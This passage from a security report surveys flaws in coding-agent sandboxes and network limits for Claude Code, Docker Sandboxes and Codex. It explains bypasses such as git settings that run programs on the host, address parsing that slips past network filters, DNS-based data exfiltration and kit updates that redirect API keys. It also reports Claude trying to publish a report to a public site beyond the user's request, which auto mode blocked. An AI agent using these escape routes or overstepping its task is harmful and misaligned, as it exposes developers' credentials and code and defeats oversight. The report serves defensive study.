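Anthropic also offers a separate program that runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox. It stops the agent from changing git's settings and hooks in the main project folder. On Linux, however, the program sets its list of protected files when it starts, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates later. Pillar got around Cursor's protections in much the same way, by creating a new repository with an unusual folder name. Anthropic advises users to review new and writable files after leaving an agent to work alone.

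Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to approved sites. The proxy checks the site's name without decrypting the traffic, so it can't detect stolen data sent to an approved site. Approving GitHub, for example, lets the agent download code but may also let it upload the developer's passwords.

Guan's bypass used a specially written address that Claude Code's filter and the operating system read differently. The filter read the address to the end and matched it to an approved site, but the operating system stopped partway through and connected to the attacker's server. Codex had the same kind of flaw because it interpreted a command differently from PowerShell.

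A simpler mistake had already disabled the limit for some users. SecurityWeek reports that for 37 days in late 2025, a Claude Code setting meant to block all network traffic allowed all of it instead. The CVE for this flaw named an underlying library instead of Claude Code, so many affected users would not have recognised it.

A network limit also has to cover every kind of traffic. Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in virtual machines, restricted web traffic but not the lookups that turn a site's name into an address, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). An agent could send stolen data to an attacker's server by including the data in a name it looked up.

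### Flaws in Docker's sandboxes

A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than an ordinary sandbox, and Anthropic's documentation lists Docker Sandboxes as one way to run Claude Code in a virtual machine. But the product had at least 13 published flaws in 2026. The stack.watch page *Docker Sandboxes*, which collects CVE records, lists 12 from June to mid-November, and Docker published another on 1 December.

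CVE-2026-121614, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes published on 3 November, was very similar to the git flaws in Codex. If a user gave a sandbox write access to a project on the host, an attacker in the sandbox could set a program for git to run in the project's git settings. When the user fetched the agent's work, Docker Sandboxes ran git on the host, and git started the program with the user's permissions. The virtual machine's isolation did not fail. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.50.0.

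The record appeared almost eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed that Codex had trusted the same git feature, though it is unclear when Docker learned of its own flaw.

The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports two other flaws, both involving files shared with the host, that Docker fixed in version 0.42.0. In both, an attacker could replace a folder with a link and get the host to open something outside the shared project. The more serious one, with a severity score of 9.4, let code in the sandbox read and change files elsewhere on a Mac.

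Copying a file out of a sandbox could be dangerous. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's copy command that could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. An attacker who had compromised a container could therefore have attacked someone collecting evidence from it. Docker Sandboxes had the same flaw until 6 August.

The December flaw undermined one of the product's main protections, which keeps API keys out of the sandbox. The agent sends requests with a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that third-party agent configurations, called kits, specify which sites should receive the key. Docker asked the user to approve those sites and recorded the answer, but never checked it again.

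The publisher of an approved kit could therefore release an update that sent the key to a different server without triggering a new prompt. Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs demonstrated this with a dummy key. The log recorded the connection as allowed but not that it had carried a key. The flaw existed for 76 days, from the release of the new approval system to the fix on 30 November. Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9 and Docker scored it 5.6 on the same severity scale. The scores differed partly because they disagreed about whether to count damage to the account behind the stolen key.

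Nearly all of these flaws were in the connections between the virtual machine and the host. A coding agent needs some of those connections to read the project, download packages and return its work. Each connection needs its own checks, which even a strong virtual machine doesn't provide.

However, the list is not a good argument for running agents without Docker Sandboxes. An agent with no isolation could read the developer's files or send out data without exploiting a flaw. A young product that many researchers examine will also tend to have more CVEs than one that nobody does.

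Docker Desktop's separate protection, Enhanced Container Isolation, failed in simpler ways. According to Docker, one release ignored the configuration for part of this protection. GCVE (2026) reports another flaw that let a container access Docker Engine because the protection checked one part of a request while the command put the dangerous setting in another. LiteLLM's check on route permissions had the same weakness.

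In both cases, an administrator looking at the settings would have thought the protection was working, so it is worth regularly trying an action that a sandbox should block, especially after an update. Anthropic similarly warns that its separate sandbox program can start normally without loading the user's settings.

### Tokens, signatures and file formats

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox is safer than trying to hide it inside. Daytona held customers' API credentials in the memory of a process in each sandbox, and its standard setup let anyone with command-line access become root without a password, so an attacker could read the credential and impersonate the customer. Anthropic's cloud service keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a more limited credential.

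A proxy can stop an attacker from copying a key, but it can't stop a hijacked agent from using it. If the key allows changes to 50 projects, the agent may be able to damage all of them without ever seeing the key, so the key's permissions still need to be limited.

Limiting what a token can access often matters more than how quickly it expires. The GitHub tokens that BeyondTrust stole from Codex expired quickly but had extensive permissions by default, according to SC Media. A token restricted to one project would have protected the user's other projects however fast the attacker was.

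Signed releases let users check that software came from the right publisher and that nobody has changed it since. They would help against tampered downloads, but much less if an attacker controlled the publisher's build system, as in the attack on LiteLLM's packages, and that system could also create signatures. They would not have prevented the Docker kit attack, because the kit's real publisher could sign a malicious update. Requiring new approval whenever the kit changed would have worked better.

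Safe model formats remove one route to code execution but don't protect the files that come with a model, such as fairseq's settings. Memory-safe languages would prevent most of the memory errors in llama.cpp.

A stronger fix is a formally verified parser, a file reader with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified, for example that it never reads past the end of the file. Such a proof could have ruled out the memory leak in Ollama. It would not stop a second program from interpreting the same data differently, as happened with PowerShell and with Claude Code's network filter, unless the specification covered both programs.

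### Ordinary bugs or a new kind of problem

One view, summed up by Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's phrase "old bugs, new ecosystems", is that vendors should secure these systems like any other software, by checking input, restricting permissions and fixing bugs. The flaws in Triton, LiteLLM and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and the git flaws in Codex and Docker Sandboxes, support this view because a more resistant model would not have stopped most of these attacks.

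Others argue instead that a program that acts on untrusted text needs a different design. The NCSC's December 2025 guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, tells developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. Fogel reaches a similar conclusion from the Codex flaw that testers at first couldn't reproduce because the model refused.

We can compare these views by asking how much harm would remain if a model obeyed every planted instruction but the vendor had fixed its ordinary bugs.

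| Attack | Harm that remains if the model always obeys |
|---|---|
| Git settings in Codex and Docker Sandboxes | None, because the model's decision doesn't matter |
| Codex's list of harmless commands | Little, if Codex now checks the command properly |
| Slack message that adds an MCP server to Cursor | None, unless the user approves the new server |
| Bug report that gives orders to Cline's sorting agent | Whatever the agent's permitted commands can reach |
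| Bug report that asks for passwords in a public reply | The agent posts the passwords |

Ordinary fixes work well against attacks that cross a boundary the software can enforce, but badly against attacks that use permissions the agent needs for its job. There are many more published examples of attacks that cross a boundary, partly because those are the flaws that get CVE numbers and win prizes at Pwn2Own.

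Some of the best evidence for checking an agent's actions against the user's request comes from cases without an attacker. According to Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to one of the company's internal drives and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the action because it was inconsistent with the user's request. A network limit would not have stopped it if developers had approved that site for normal work.

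But auto mode also relies on a model, so such mistakes are less likely but still possible. In a test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's reviewer missed 12% of synthetic attacks. It still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it using some of those attacks.

The NCSC guidance recommends limits that don't depend on a model. Its most concrete rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. For example, an agent that processes emails from strangers should not have tools that strangers aren't allowed to use.

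This rule is hard to apply literally to coding agents. An agent that read a stranger's bug report would lose permission to change the code, so it couldn't fix the bug. Under a looser version, the agent could edit a copy of the project but would lose its credentials and network access until a person had reviewed the changes. That would prevent most theft, though the reviewer would still have to notice any malicious code.

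David C also advises companies to record the model's input, output and tool calls, and to investigate failed calls, because attackers often need several attempts. Marking which text comes from outside makes attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is much less useful, since attackers can always reword their instructions. He recommends avoiding products that promise to stop prompt injection, and avoiding language models altogether where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

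Companies can combine these approaches, and many can avoid the hardest cases by separating tasks. Cline's sorting agent had to read reports from strangers, but it didn't need any route to the tokens used to publish Cline.
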